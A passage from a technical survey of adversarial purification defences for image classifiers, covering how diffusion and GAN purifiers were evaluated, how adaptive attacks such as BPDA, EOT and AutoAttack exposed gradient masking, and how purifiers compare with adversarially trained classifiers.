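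The two-stage method also has a weakness, because the stored attacks are suited to the purifier as it was before fine-tuning. Once the purifier's weights change, the attacks are out of date, much like the oblivious attacks this training is supposed to replace. Repeating the first stage periodically would fix this but require more computation.

### What the training costs

Training on stored attacks takes one forward and one backward pass per batch. Generating the attacks during training with ten steps of PGD raises this to eleven of each, and every pass goes through both networks. FGSM needs only two of each, which is presumably why it is used for fine-tuning. Random masks or noise can require more passes, since one gradient reflects only one draw.

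The size of the purifier matters even more. Lin and colleagues report that generating 1,000 images and fine-tuning on them took 62 seconds with their GAN and 144 minutes with a diffusion model, about 140 times as long. The fine-tuned MaskDiT purifier is also slow to run. Dou and colleagues measured 29.73 seconds on CIFAR-10 at a batch size of 32, compared with 12.39 seconds for DiffPure.

The classification loss also needs correct labels, whereas Liao's purifier and NRP were trained without them. But the feature distance in joint adversarial training, as outlined above, needs no labels because it compares an attacked image with its own original. The classifier's prediction on the clean image could also serve as the label, though the purifier would then learn to preserve the classifier's mistakes.

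Reducing the purifier's dependence on a particular classifier is harder. Dou and colleagues fine-tuned their purifier with one classifier, WideResNet-28-10, then tested it with a larger one, WideResNet-70-16. Robust accuracy was 58.37%, compared with 52.07% for the purifier without fine-tuning and 63.94% in their main test of the larger classifier, where the purifier was presumably fine-tuned with that classifier. About half the gain from fine-tuning therefore carried over. This is far better than Vaishnavi and colleagues achieved on CIFAR-10, but the two WideResNets are closely related. With a ResNet-50, robust accuracy was 54.22%.

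Hoang and colleagues instead adjust the classifier, training it on purified images as well as the original ones. This gives up the advantage of leaving the classifier unchanged, and it doesn't help someone who can only send images to a classifier and read its output. For that case, Vaishnavi and colleagues suggest estimating the classifier's gradient by changing the purified image slightly and measuring how the output changes. Estimating a single gradient for a CIFAR-10 image this way would take more than 3,000 queries if each colour value were changed separately.

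## Testing against an attacker who knows about the purifier

APE-GAN looked strong in its original tests, but the attacks in those tests did not account for the purifier. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner attacked the purifier and classifier together and succeeded every time.

### How APE-GAN and MagNet failed

Carlini and Wagner took Shen and colleagues' published code and changed one thing in their own attack. Its function f normally uses the classifier's raw scores Z for the attacked image x′. They used the scores for the purified image instead:

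$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(P(x'))_i - Z(P(x'))_t,\; 0\Big)$$

The rest of the attack stayed the same, including its search for the smallest change that produces the wrong label t. They ran it on 1,000 test images from each collection, choosing each target label at random. The table gives the success rates and the mean straight-line distance between original and attacked images. It also includes results for Meng and Chen's system, MagNet.

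| Defence | Images | Success with defence | Distance without defence | Distance with defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| APE-GAN | MNIST | 100% | 2.04 | 2.17 |
| APE-GAN | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| MagNet | MNIST | 99% | 1.64 | 2.25 |
| MagNet | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 |

With APE-GAN, the attacker had to change MNIST digits only 6% more. On CIFAR-10 the increase was 67%, which is more than the "slight increase" the paper describes. The CIFAR-10 changes were still small, since their distance of 0.72, spread evenly over the image, is only a little over three brightness steps per colour value.

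Carlini and Wagner also measured how far these images were from their originals before and after purification. The average distance rose from 4.3 to 5.8. (Neither number matches the distances in the table, and the paper doesn't explain why, so only the comparison between them is useful.) Purification also strengthened faint lines in the attacked images. The attack was using the purifier to enlarge its perturbation, as in the robustness degradation effect.

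MagNet called for a different attack, because Meng and Chen had claimed security only against attackers who lack the purifier's weights. They trained several autoencoders and picked one at random, so that an attacker could not know which one would process the image. Carlini and Wagner accepted these terms. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own, separate from the defender's 16, and looked for a single perturbation that worked against all of them:

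$$\min_{x'}\; \lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2 + c\sum_j f_j(x') + d\sum_j \max\big(D_j(x')-\tau_j,\,0\big)$$

Here f_j is the function above with copy j as the purifier. D_j is the score from copy j's detector, which flags an image when the score exceeds the threshold τ_j. The attacker's detectors were stricter than the real ones, flagging 1% of clean images instead of 0.1%, and the wrong label had to win by a margin. Both choices allowed for differences between the copies and the real system. A perturbation that fools 32 similar purifiers will probably fool another one too, so secret weights and a random choice gave little protection.

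Carlini and Wagner concluded that even a defence that relies on secret weights needs to be tested against attacks computed on a copy of the defence, not only on an unprotected classifier.

### When the gradient misleads the attacker

APE-GAN is an ordinary network, so the attacker could use the chain rule to compute a good gradient. Other purifiers add random noise, round numbers or loop through many steps. A standard attack may then fail even though harmful perturbations exist, because the gradient no longer leads to them. Researchers call this gradient masking.

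Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which the design of a defence can cause it:

- An operation such as JPEG compression has no useful derivative.
- Random noise makes the gradient from one run a poor guide to the next.
- A long loop multiplies so many derivatives together that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or explodes.

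They examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on such gradients. They defeated six of these completely and one partly. Two of the seven were purifiers, including PixelDefend, which moves an image towards ones to which a generative model assigns high probability. Their attack cut PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a reported 46% to 9%.

Defense-GAN, tested on MNIST, was partly successful, with 45% of attacks getting through. However, Athalye and colleagues found images that the GAN could generate and that still fooled the classifier. A perfect Defense-GAN would return these images unchanged, so the actual system kept some accuracy only because its search was imperfect.

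Masking often leaves signs in the results:

- A one-step attack does more harm than a many-step attack.
- An attack that uses no gradients does more harm than one that does.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.
- An attack with no limit on its budget still fails on some images.

In AToP's ablations, 20 steps of PGD did less harm than a single step of FGSM, which is one of these signs. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticises papers that treat the list of five signs as a sufficient test, because some cases of masking show none of them.

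### Replacing the gradient, or averaging it

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) is for purifiers without a usable derivative. The program runs the real purifier forwards, but on the way back it uses the derivative of a simpler function. Since a purifier's output should resemble its input, the usual choice is the identity, the function that returns its input unchanged:

$$\nabla_x L\big(C(P(x)), y\big) \approx \nabla_u L\big(C(u), y\big)\Big|_{u=P(x)}$$

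The attacker purifies the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the purified image, and uses that gradient to update the original image. This omits the purifier's Jacobian, J_P(x), which the chain rule would include. Each step is therefore slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps.

The approximation can fail even when the purifier hardly changes its input. In the made-up world of paired pixels, the averaging purifier returns natural images unchanged. The classifier's weights are 1.1 and −0.9, so BPDA with the identity darkens every left pixel and brightens every right one. Averaging cancels these changes, and the score stays at 10. An attack that uses the exact gradient darkens both pixels and lowers the score to 6.9. A tester who relied on BPDA here would conclude that the attacker could do nothing. When the purifier is a single network, the exact gradient can be computed,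 so the test should include it.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with randomness by averaging the gradient over K runs of the purifier, each with fresh random numbers ω:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_\omega\Big[L\big(C(P_\omega(x)), y\big)\Big] \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_x L\big(C(P_{\omega_k}(x)), y\big)$$

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. If the true gradient for a pixel is 0.1 and the purifier's noise adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1, a single run gives the right sign just 54% of the time. Averaging 100 runs raises that to 84% but takes 100 times the computation. Diffusion purifiers need particular care because they combine randomness with repeated calls to a network, both of which obscure the gradient, according to *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023).

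### AutoAttack and its limits

PGD can also fail because of its settings. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blame its fixed step size and the usual classification loss. Suppose a classifier gives three labels the raw scores 4, 2 and 1, and the first label is correct. Its probability is 0.84, and the loss has a useful gradient. If every score were 100 times as large, the classifier would make exactly the same decisions, but the probability would round to 1 and the gradient to 0. Croce and Hein's alternative is

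$$\text{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where z_y is the score of the correct label, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. It equals −2/3 in both cases, so rescaling the scores cannot hide the gradient.

AutoAttack combines four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the usual loss and the other using a form of the new loss that targets specific wrong labels. FAB searches for the smallest change to the input that changes the predicted class. Square Attack tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help. It needs only the classifier's scores, so it can succeed where gradients are useless. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers, and in all but two cases they found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported.

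AutoAttack was proposed as a minimum test for new defences, but Croce and colleagues say its design suits fixed classifiers, not purifiers that optimise each input. They also point out that when AutoAttack fails to fool the classifier, it returns the original image by default. A tester who attacks a robust classifier and then purifies the results may therefore be testing mostly clean images. For one purifier, measured accuracy fell from 67.0% to 63.9% when the tester used an attack that returned its worst perturbation instead.

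### NRP's test with a substitute purifier

Naseer and colleagues tested NRP against an attacker who knew its training data and method but not its weights. They trained two substitute purifiers, a residual network and a U-Net, and put each in front of a ResNet-152. Then they attacked these systems with BPDA and the strongest transfer attack from their main comparison, DIM with shifted copies, using ten steps and a budget of 16/255. They gave the resulting images to six other classifiers protected by the real NRP.

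| Success rate of the attack (%) | Inception-ResNet-v2 | The same, adversarially trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No NRP, attack on ResNet-152 alone | 74.2 | 47.7 |
| NRP, attack through the residual network | 19.6 | 16.1 |
| NRP, attack through the U-Net | 19.5 | 18.8 |

Naseer and colleagues report relative gains of 74% and 66% over having no purifier. But judging whether the attacker's knowledge mattered requires a comparison with an attacker who ignores NRP. In the paper's main results for the adversarially trained classifier, the transfer attack computed on ResNet-152 alone got past NRP 17.8% of the time. With the substitutes, it succeeded 16.1% and 18.8% of the time. Knowing about the defence therefore barely helped the attacker, which suggests that the attack was weak more than that the defence was strong.

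The attack had to transfer to a different purifier and a different classifier. Carlini and Wagner's attacker, by contrast, knew the classifier, used 32 copies of the purifier and ran 10,000 steps. An attacker with NRP's real weights can do everything an attacker with a substitute can, and can also compute the real gradient. Accuracy under the substitute attack is therefore only an upper limit on accuracy against that attacker, and the test doesn't measure how much lower the true figure is.

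The paper's supplement briefly tests an attack that uses NRP's real weights. With random noise added before purification, NRP kept 63.0% accuracy on ImageNet at 16/255, compared with 73.5% on clean images. This attack also had just ten steps, and it aimed for a random wrong label, which is harder for an attacker than causing any mistake. It used BPDA, which approximates gradients, although NRP is a single network whose gradient can be computed exactly. Naseer and colleagues also do not mention averaging over the noise. The 63.0% is therefore weak evidence that NRP resists an attacker who has its weights.

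### One attack against eight purifiers

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found in 2026 that a well-chosen copy can be far more effective. The attacker has one diffusion purifier, DDIM, shortened to three denoising steps so that its exact gradient is practical to compute. The attack is plain PGD with 40 steps, five noise draws per step and a budget of 4/255. The resulting images then go to eight other purifiers, all in front of the same ordinary ResNet-50. The attacker never queries these eight defended systems.

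The table shows success rates in percent for five of the eight targets. DiffPure, ContrastDiff and SSNI are diffusion purifiers.

| Target | Oblivious PGD | BPDA through DDIM | Exact gradient through DDIM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean filter | 31.4 | 77.6 | 94.2 |
| JPEG compression | 19.4 | 54.2 | 82.2 |
| DiffPure | 6.0 | 15.8 | 63.6 |
| ContrastDiff | 5.0 | 15.8 | 58.0 |
| SSNI | 6.2 | 64.0 | 91.2 |
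| Average of all eight | 16.5 | 47.6 | 79.5 |

(The study's own average of 80.4% includes the classifier without a purifier.)

The study attributes BPDA's uneven results to how much each purifier changes a clean image. Filters and compression return something close to their input, so the identity function is a reasonable substitute for them. It is a poor substitute for diffusion purifiers, which change even clean images in structured ways.

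This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. The BPDA attack always went through DDIM, so its good results on filters show that its images transfer well, not that BPDA works on a filter's own gradient. The explanation also doesn't fit SSNI, a diffusion purifier on which BPDA reached 64.0%. The finding that exact gradients beat BPDA is better supported, because it holds for all eight targets.

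The choice of copy mattered as much as the gradient. When the attacker used the mean filter as the copy, the attack succeeded every time on that filter but only 7.4% of the time against DiffPure, so a tester with a weak copy could easily mistake DiffPure for a strong defence.

The study tests only attackers who know the classifier, and it includes no single-pass trained purifier such as APE-GAN or NRP. Some successes against filters may be errors that would occur without an attack. The study lists the mean filter's clean accuracy as 87.0%, despite reporting that it used only images that every system labelled correctly. Such errors could not explain the results for the diffusion purifiers shown here, whose clean accuracy is above 95%.

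### Purifiers that optimise each input

Some purifiers solve a small optimisation problem for each image. Croce and colleagues re-examined nine defences that adapt at test time, seven of which correct the input. One of them, AID-Purifier, weakened the classifier on CIFAR-10. The table gives robust accuracy in percent for five of the others, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| What the purifier does | Reported | Re-tested | Classifier alone | Running time |
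| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Makes the labels of two altered copies agree (SOAP) | 51.02 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |
| Adds noise, then follows a generative model | 69.71 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |
| Raises confidence in the classifier's first answer | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |
| Lowers a loss that compares altered copies and other images | 63.83 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
| Raises the loss for all labels together | 65.70 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46× |

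SOAP had the largest fall, although its inventors had tried an informed attack. *Online Adversarial Purification Based on Self-Supervised Learning* (Shi, Holtz and Mishne, 2021) trains the classifier on a second task that needs no labels. In the version tested here, the task is to give similar scores to two altered copies of the same image. At test time, SOAP adjusts the image in five steps to lower the loss on this task. The inventors' informed attack raises the classification loss while keeping the loss on the second task low, but it was no more effective than an attack that ignored SOAP.

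But that attack computes both losses on the image before the five corrective steps purify it. Accuracy in the original results was also slightly lower under one-step FGSM (51.02%) than under PGD (51.42%), which was a warning sign. Croce and colleagues instead averaged the classifier's gradients over the intermediate images that SOAP produces, to push all of them towards a wrong label, and accuracy fell to 3.7%.

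The original test of the purifier that adds noise used BPDA with the identity. Croce and colleagues noticed that the purifier's steps are ordinary network calls with exact gradients. Their attack used 200 noise draws per step and halved the purifier's accuracy to 33.7%. The purifier still provides some protection, since the classifier alone scores zero.

The purifier that raises confidence couldn't have helped, because making a classifier more confident in its first answer doesn't change that answer. Any apparent gain has to come from masking. An attack that uses only the final label gave 66.6% both with and without the purifier.

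### PurSAMERE and fixed randomness

Hoang and colleagues designed PurSAMERE so that its test results would not depend on luck. It uses a network s, trained to recognise the noise in noisy images, to compute

$$R(x;\sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\lVert \xi + \sigma\, s(x+\sigma\xi;\sigma)\rVert_2^2\big]$$

The program adds random noise to the image and measures the network's error in estimating that noise. This error tends to be smaller for typical images than for attacked ones. The purifier therefore searches near the input for an image with a low error, working through 232 noise levels from strong to weak.

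Before each step, it moves a short way in the direction that raises R and computes the gradient there. This steers the search towards broad minima of R and away from narrow ones, which may be errors of the network. Hoang and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the result approaches a local peak in the density of natural images as the noise shrinks.

R would normally vary with the noise drawn, but PurSAMERE fixes the random seeds so that the same input always gives the same output. An attacker who knows the seeds can therefore treat it as an ordinary fixed function and doesn't need EOT. The table shows accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The search radius is the furthest straight-line distance the purifier may move an image.

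| Search radius | Clean | Oblivious attack | Informed attack, 20 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 91.18 | 87.88 | 48.17 |
| 2.5 | 88.45 | 86.73 | 63.35 |
| 3 | 85.68 | 84.17 | 69.08 |

The smallest radius is by far the worst choice against an attacker who knows the purifier, even though it looks best under the oblivious attack. The best diffusion purifier in the comparison, also tested with random numbers known to the attacker, kept 39.16% accuracy. PurSAMERE kept 67.9% accuracy on 1,000 images under a longer attack of 200 smaller steps.

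Fixed seeds remove randomness as a cause of masking, but the loop of 232 steps remains a possible cause. Hoang and colleagues attacked it only through BPDA with the identity, which may not suit PurSAMERE because the purifier can move an image by up to 3, while an attack of 8/255 moves it by at most about 1.7. They report no attack that works without gradients, and none that uses the intermediate images, as the attack that defeated SOAP did. Until someone tries both, 69.08% is best read as a loose upper limit.

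### A test procedure

These cases suggest the following order, with the cheap tests first.

1. **Clean accuracy.** Run the same clean images through the classifier with and without the purifier. Record which ones the purifier spoils, so that later tests don't credit those mistakes to the attacker.
2. **Oblivious attack.** Attack the classifier alone, then purify the results. Check that the software returns its worst perturbation when an attack fails. A purifier that does badly here needs no further testing.
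3. **Transfer from a copy.** Train several purifiers by the same method from different random starts, and attack all of them at once. Add a stronger purifier of another kind if one is available.
4. **Full-pipeline attack.** Use the real weights and the exact gradient. Where no exact gradient exists, try BPDA with more than one replacement, including the intermediate images of a loop. For a random purifier, keep increasing the number of draws until accuracy stops falling. Use several losses and starting points, then run Square Attack and an attack that sees only labels.
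5. **Attack on the detector as well.** If the system flags inputs, add the detector's score to the attack, as Carlini and Wagner did for MagNet, and try different weights for it. The attacker wins when the label is wrong and the detector raises no flag.
6. **Growing budgets.** Repeat the strongest attack with larger and larger budgets. Accuracy should keep falling and finally reach zero, because an attacker with no limit can replace the whole picture.
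7. **Comparison with the classifier alone.** Give the unprotected classifier an equally thorough test, using the attacks that work best on it.

Athalye and colleagues recommend counting an image as correctly classified only if the classifier gets it right under every attack. If one attack fools the classifier on half the images and another fools it on the other half, accuracy is 50% under each attack alone but zero against an attacker who can try both.

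### Reading a results table

The numbers below are invented. They describe a purifier that adds random noise, placed in front of an adversarially trained classifier with no detector. Each entry is accuracy in percent on 1,000 images, at a budget of 8/255 unless the row lists a different one. The full-pipeline attacks in the middle column use one noise draw per gradient, and those in the right-hand column average each gradient over 20 draws.

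| Test | Classifier alone | With purifier, one draw | With purifier, 20 draws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean images | 88 | 85 | 85 |
| Oblivious PGD | 51 | 74 | 74 |
| Transfer from copies | – | 58 | 47 |
| Full pipeline, FGSM | 60 | 49 | 52 |
| Full pipeline, PGD | 51 | 55 | 34 |
| Square Attack | 57 | 46 | 46 |
| Survives every attack above | 50 | 40 | 33 |
| Full pipeline, PGD at 16/255 | 20 | 48 | 9 |
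| Full pipeline, PGD at 32/255 | 2 | 46 | 0 |

Testing only with the oblivious attack, which ignores the purifier, would suggest that the purifier raises robust accuracy from 51% to 74%. Running PGD on the full pipeline with one random draw reduces the apparent gain to four points over the classifier alone.

The rest of the middle column contradicts this. FGSM and Square Attack, which uses no gradients, both lower accuracy more than PGD does. Quadrupling the budget lowers accuracy only from 55% to 46%. All three results indicate that PGD is getting stuck, probably because the purifier's randomness makes the gradients noisy.

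Averaging 20 draws confirms it. PGD now lowers accuracy more than FGSM and Square Attack do, and accuracy falls to zero as the budget grows. With the purifier, only 33% of the images are still classified correctly under every attack, compared with 50% without it. With 1,000 images, the margin of error on each figure is about three points, so chance cannot explain the 17-point drop in robust accuracy, and a better attack on the purifier could only increase it. The purifier also lowers clean accuracy by three points, so this classifier performs better without it.

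## When to prefer a diffusion model or a robust classifier

APE-GAN, NRP and AToP all need attacked images to train on, and all use a detector. A diffusion model needs neither, because it has already learned to turn noisy images into clean ones. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which is based on this idea, and most later purification papers use it as a baseline.

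### Adding noise and removing it

DiffPure first mixes the attacked image with Gaussian noise ϵ:

$$x_{t^*} = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x_{\text{adv}} + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon$$

The number α is close to 1 when there is little noise and falls as the time step t* grows. A pretrained diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, and the result goes to the unchanged classifier.

CIFAR-10 experiments commonly set t* to 100 on a scale of 1,000. With the standard noise schedule, α is then about 0.90. The noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32 on the −1 to 1 scale that diffusion models normally use for pixel values. An attack of 8/255 changes each value by about 0.06 on that scale, so the noise is roughly five times as large.

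But the noise alone does not defeat the attack. In the made-up world of paired pixels, this much noise typically moves the classifier's score by about 5, while the attack moves it by 31.4, so the classifier still labels the noisy image dark. The denoising undoes the attack, because a network that has learned that paired pixels are equal will average them, which returns the score to about 10.

The noise matters because it gives the network the kind of input it trained on. In the one-number example, clean cats are at −1, clean dogs are at +1 and an attacked cat is at −0.7. With noise of standard deviation 0.05, the attacked cat is six standard deviations from the nearest clean image. The network has almost never trained on such an input, so its output may be unpredictable. With noise of 0.3, the distance is only one standard deviation, which is common in training. With noise of 1, 16% of clean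 cats land on the dogs' side of zero, and the network will probably restore them as dogs.

Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images can only move closer together as the noise grows, though the theorem doesn't give the rate. They also showed that the distance between the purified image and the clean one is at most the length of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with the noise. This bound is lowest with no noise, when DiffPure returns the attacked image unchanged, so it accounts for the error that noise adds but not for how much of the attack it removes.

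Training a diffusion model requires neither a detector nor a classifier. The program adds the noise itself, so it can penalise the squared error in the network's estimate of that noise. This target does not change in response to the network, so training cannot cycle as it does between the players in the xy game. A perfect model would match the distribution of clean images, which is also what APE-GAN's detector rewards, and it could likewise return a flawless image of the wrong class.

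### How much noise to add

*FlowPure* (Collaert et al.) measured the trade-off for DiffPure on CIFAR-10. The informed attack was DiffHammer, a 2024 method designed for diffusion purifiers. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs of the purifier on each image, with attacks at 8/255.

| Noise step t* | Clean | Oblivious PGD | DiffHammer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 93.5 | 91.1 | 17.8 |
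| 80 | 91.6 | 90.4 | 35.3 |
| 100 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 39.7 |
| 130 | 87.0 | 86.5 | 41.8 |
| 150 | 85.1 | 84.7 | 41.7 |

The least noise works best against the oblivious attack and by far the worst against the informed one. PurSAMERE's search radius showed the same pattern, so anyone who tunes a purifier on oblivious attacks is likely to set the noise or radius too low. Beyond step 130, more noise only lowers clean accuracy.

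### How DiffPure's scores fell

In 2022 Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure beat the best adversarially trained classifiers under AutoAttack by up to 5.44 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.68 on ImageNet. Its lead reached 36 points against types of attack the classifiers had not trained on.

Those tests did account for the purifier. Applying the chain rule through it normally takes a lot of memory, because the program must store the results of every denoising step. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation along the denoising path. Its memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps. The method is exact in theory, but numerical errors can make the gradient inaccurate.

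In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim computed gradients through a surrogate, a version of the purifier that removes the same noise in fewer, longer steps, so that they could use the ordinary chain rule. Their PGD attack took 200 steps and averaged the gradient over 20 noise draws at each step. The table shows DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attack can change each pixel value by at most 8/255.

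| Attack | Robust accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| BPDA | 81.45 |
| PGD with the adjoint method | 74.38 |
| AutoAttack with the surrogate | 63.60 |
| PGD with the surrogate | 46.84 |

The surrogate's gradient is also an approximation, but a good one. Li and colleagues computed the full gradient by storing some intermediate results and recalculating the rest, and measured 45.83% with the same number of steps and draws.

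Other purifiers lost more. GDMP, a diffusion purifier that keeps its output close to the input, dropped from 75.59% to 24.06%. DISCO, which uses no diffusion model and is trained with a pixel loss on attacked images, dropped from 47.18% to 0%.

DiffHammer then reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 40.64% in the main test by Collaert and colleagues. Because DiffPure is random, they also ran it ten times on each attacked image, and it gave the right label in all ten runs for 17.70% of images. An attacker who can resubmit an image needs only one failure. But the attack did not cause all of these failures, since DiffPure labelled only 73.69% of clean images correctly in all ten runs.

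ADBM scored 32.35% in the same test, below DiffPure, although Li and colleagues, who developed ADBM, had found it more robust than DiffPure. This result should not settle which purifier is better, because the attacks were not equally good. The attacker used ADBM's real denoising steps but a shortened copy of DiffPure.

### Mapping attacked images straight to clean ones

FlowPure comes in two versions. One skips the noise and learns a path from each attacked image to its clean original. During training, the program picks a random point on the straight line between them and teaches a network v to predict the direction and distance of the whole journey:

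$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_{\text{adv}} + t\,x, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \big\lVert v(x_t, t) - (x - x_{\text{adv}})\big\rVert^2$$

For an attacked cat at −0.7, the correct prediction is a change of −0.3 at every point on the line. The program purifies deterministically in ten steps, each a tenth of the predicted change, so the cat moves by −0.03 at a time and ends at −1. The other version trains only on clean images and random noise, and purifies much as DiffPure does.

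The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10. The direct version was trained on PGD images, with a limit on how much the attack could change each pixel. The third column gives accuracy against a related attack that instead limits the straight-line distance between the original and attacked images.

| Purifier | Clean | Oblivious PGD | Oblivious, distance budget | DiffHammer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
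| None | 95.81 | 0.04 | – | – |
| FlowPure, direct | 96.00 | 92.23 | 16.40 | 1.17 |
| FlowPure, noise | 89.60 | 88.81 | 89.07 | 43.12 |
| DiffPure | 89.99 | 89.10 | 89.25 | 40.64 |

The direct version has an advantage only against the attack it was trained on. An attack with a different kind of perturbation budget defeats it, even when the attacker doesn't know a purifier exists. The purifier seems to have learned what one family of perturbations looks like more than what clean images look like. The noise version leads DiffPure by only 2.5 points under DiffHammer, on samples of 512 images, so the lead could easily be chance.

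### Damage to ordinary images

Clean accuracy on a standard test set may not reflect all the harm a purifier does. Classifiers usually train on recoloured or rotated copies of images as well as the originals, so they can recognise an oddly coloured cat. Diffusion models usually train without such copies, because they are meant to generate natural pictures. They may therefore make an unusual but harmless image look more typical.

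Chen and Lu tested this in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* by giving ImageNet pictures the colours of other pictures. The diffusion purifiers lost about twice as much accuracy as Chen and Lu's own purifier, MAEP. During training, MAEP hides half of an attacked image's small patches and learns to return clean versions of all the patches, but it hides none at test time. The average image-quality scores imply that DiffPure's output differed from the original ImageNet pictures by roughly 13 brightness steps per colour value, and MAEP's by fewer than five.

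The next table shows the percent accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet under an oblivious AutoAttack at 4/255. The DiffPure figures come from an earlier paper, so the conditions may not match exactly.

| Purifier | Clean | Robust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80.85 | 0 |
| MAEP, trained on ImageNet | 77.97 | 73.94 |
| MAEP, trained on CIFAR-10 | 77.84 | 70.62 |
| DiffPure | 70.01 | 67.11 |

A MAEP purifier trained only on CIFAR-10's tiny images worked nearly as well on ImageNet as one trained on ImageNet. This suggests that MAEP learns to remove the fine texture of an attack and needs little information about the objects in the image.

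Chen and Lu also argue that diffusion purifiers transfer poorly between datasets, but their evidence for this is less clear. When they put a DiffPure trained on CIFAR-10 in front of a CIFAR-100 classifier, robust accuracy fell from 61.19% to 40.00%, but clean accuracy rose from 61.98% to 81.00%, close to the 81.66% the classifier scored alone. A purifier that damages unfamiliar images should lower clean accuracy, so these results look more like those of a purifier that changed the images too little, as DiffPure does when it adds less noise.

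There are also two reasons not to rely on MAEP's high scores. First, its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was higher on attacked images (76.22%) than on clean ones (73.67%), a warning sign of label leakage. Second, its training loss extends that of DISCO, whose accuracy fell to zero under Lee and Kim's attack, and Chen and Lu report no such test for MAEP.

### Purifiers and robust classifiers on the same test

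The best-documented comparison with adversarially trained classifiers comes from Nguyen and colleagues' work on *NADD* (2026). Their purifier adds far more noise than DiffPure does. To preserve the original image, it pulls the sample towards a random point close to the input during the early denoising steps. The pull has to stop before denoising ends, or the purifier rebuilds the attack along with the image and robust accuracy is close to zero. Nguyen and colleagues attribute GDMP's collapse to the same mechanism.

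The table shows Lee and Kim's CIFAR-10 comparison at 8/255, in percent. The smaller network is a WideResNet-28-10 and the larger is a WideResNet-70-16. For each size, I list the robust classifier with the highest AutoAttack score. Their purifier repeats DiffPure's noising and denoising eight times, gradually changing the amount of noise.

| Defence | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Lower of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
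| Smaller network, robust classifier | 87.51 | 66.01 | 63.38 | 63.38 |
| Smaller network, Lee and Kim | 90.16 | 55.82 | 70.47 | 55.82 |
| Smaller network, NADD | 90.22 | 59.52 | 71.09 | 59.52 |
| Larger network, robust classifier | 92.22 | 69.97 | 66.56 | 66.56 |
| Larger network, Lee and Kim | 90.53 | 56.88 | 70.31 | 56.88 |
| Larger network, NADD | 90.68 | 60.01 | 70.98 | 60.01 |

Purifiers again look stronger under AutoAttack, and robust classifiers under PGD. On the smaller network, NADD leads by 7.7 points under AutoAttack but trails by 6.5 under PGD. A real attacker would use whichever attack works, so the fairest comparison is the last column, where the robust classifiers lead by 3.9 and 6.6 points. Only the larger gap is convincing, because NADD's robust figures come from 512 images and are uncertain by about four points. The fine-tuned AMRM-Pure reached 62.13% under PGD with the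 smaller network, which closes most of the gap.

The order changes when the attacker is limited to a straight-line (L2) distance of 0.5. On the smaller network, taking the lower score each time, Lee and Kim's purifier reaches 83.59% and NADD 81.03%, compared with 78.80% for the best classifier. On the larger network, the three are within two points of each other. Even classifiers trained for this limit have no clear advantage.

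These comparisons probably favor the purifiers, because the classifiers in them date from 2022 or earlier. Robust classifiers have improved considerably on CIFAR-100. Chen and Lu list one from 2021 with 32.06% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and one from 2023 with 39.18%. Anyone choosing now should check the newest entries on RobustBench, the public leaderboard for robust classifiers. Its scores come from AutoAttack, but readers should compare them with a purifier's accuracy under a strong PGD attack, not under AutoAttack.

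The ImageNet tests differ too much for a firm ranking. Nguyen and colleagues report a record 44.23% robust accuracy for NADD at 4/255, ahead of 42.15% for Lee and Kim's purifier and 39.11% for the best robust classifier they list. Their table presents all three as AutoAttack results, but *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* lists the 42.15% under PGD, which is the harder test for a purifier. Nguyen and colleagues give no PGD result for NADD on ImageNet. NADD's advantage over that classifier is much clearer in clean accuracy, at 76.23% compared with 63.86%.

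### Noise without denoising

If the noise provides much of the defense, the slow denoising might be unnecessary. Bai and colleagues examined this in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026). Speaker verification checks whether two recordings come from the same person. When they removed the denoising from AudioPure, a version of DiffPure for sound, the error rate under an oblivious attack rose only from 3.85% to 4.05%.

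They then trained a network to generate better noise. For each recording, the network predicts a pattern, mixes it with about the same amount of random noise, and adds the mixture to the recording. Training keeps the verification system's weights fixed and rewards noise that leaves the voice recognisable in both clean and attacked recordings.

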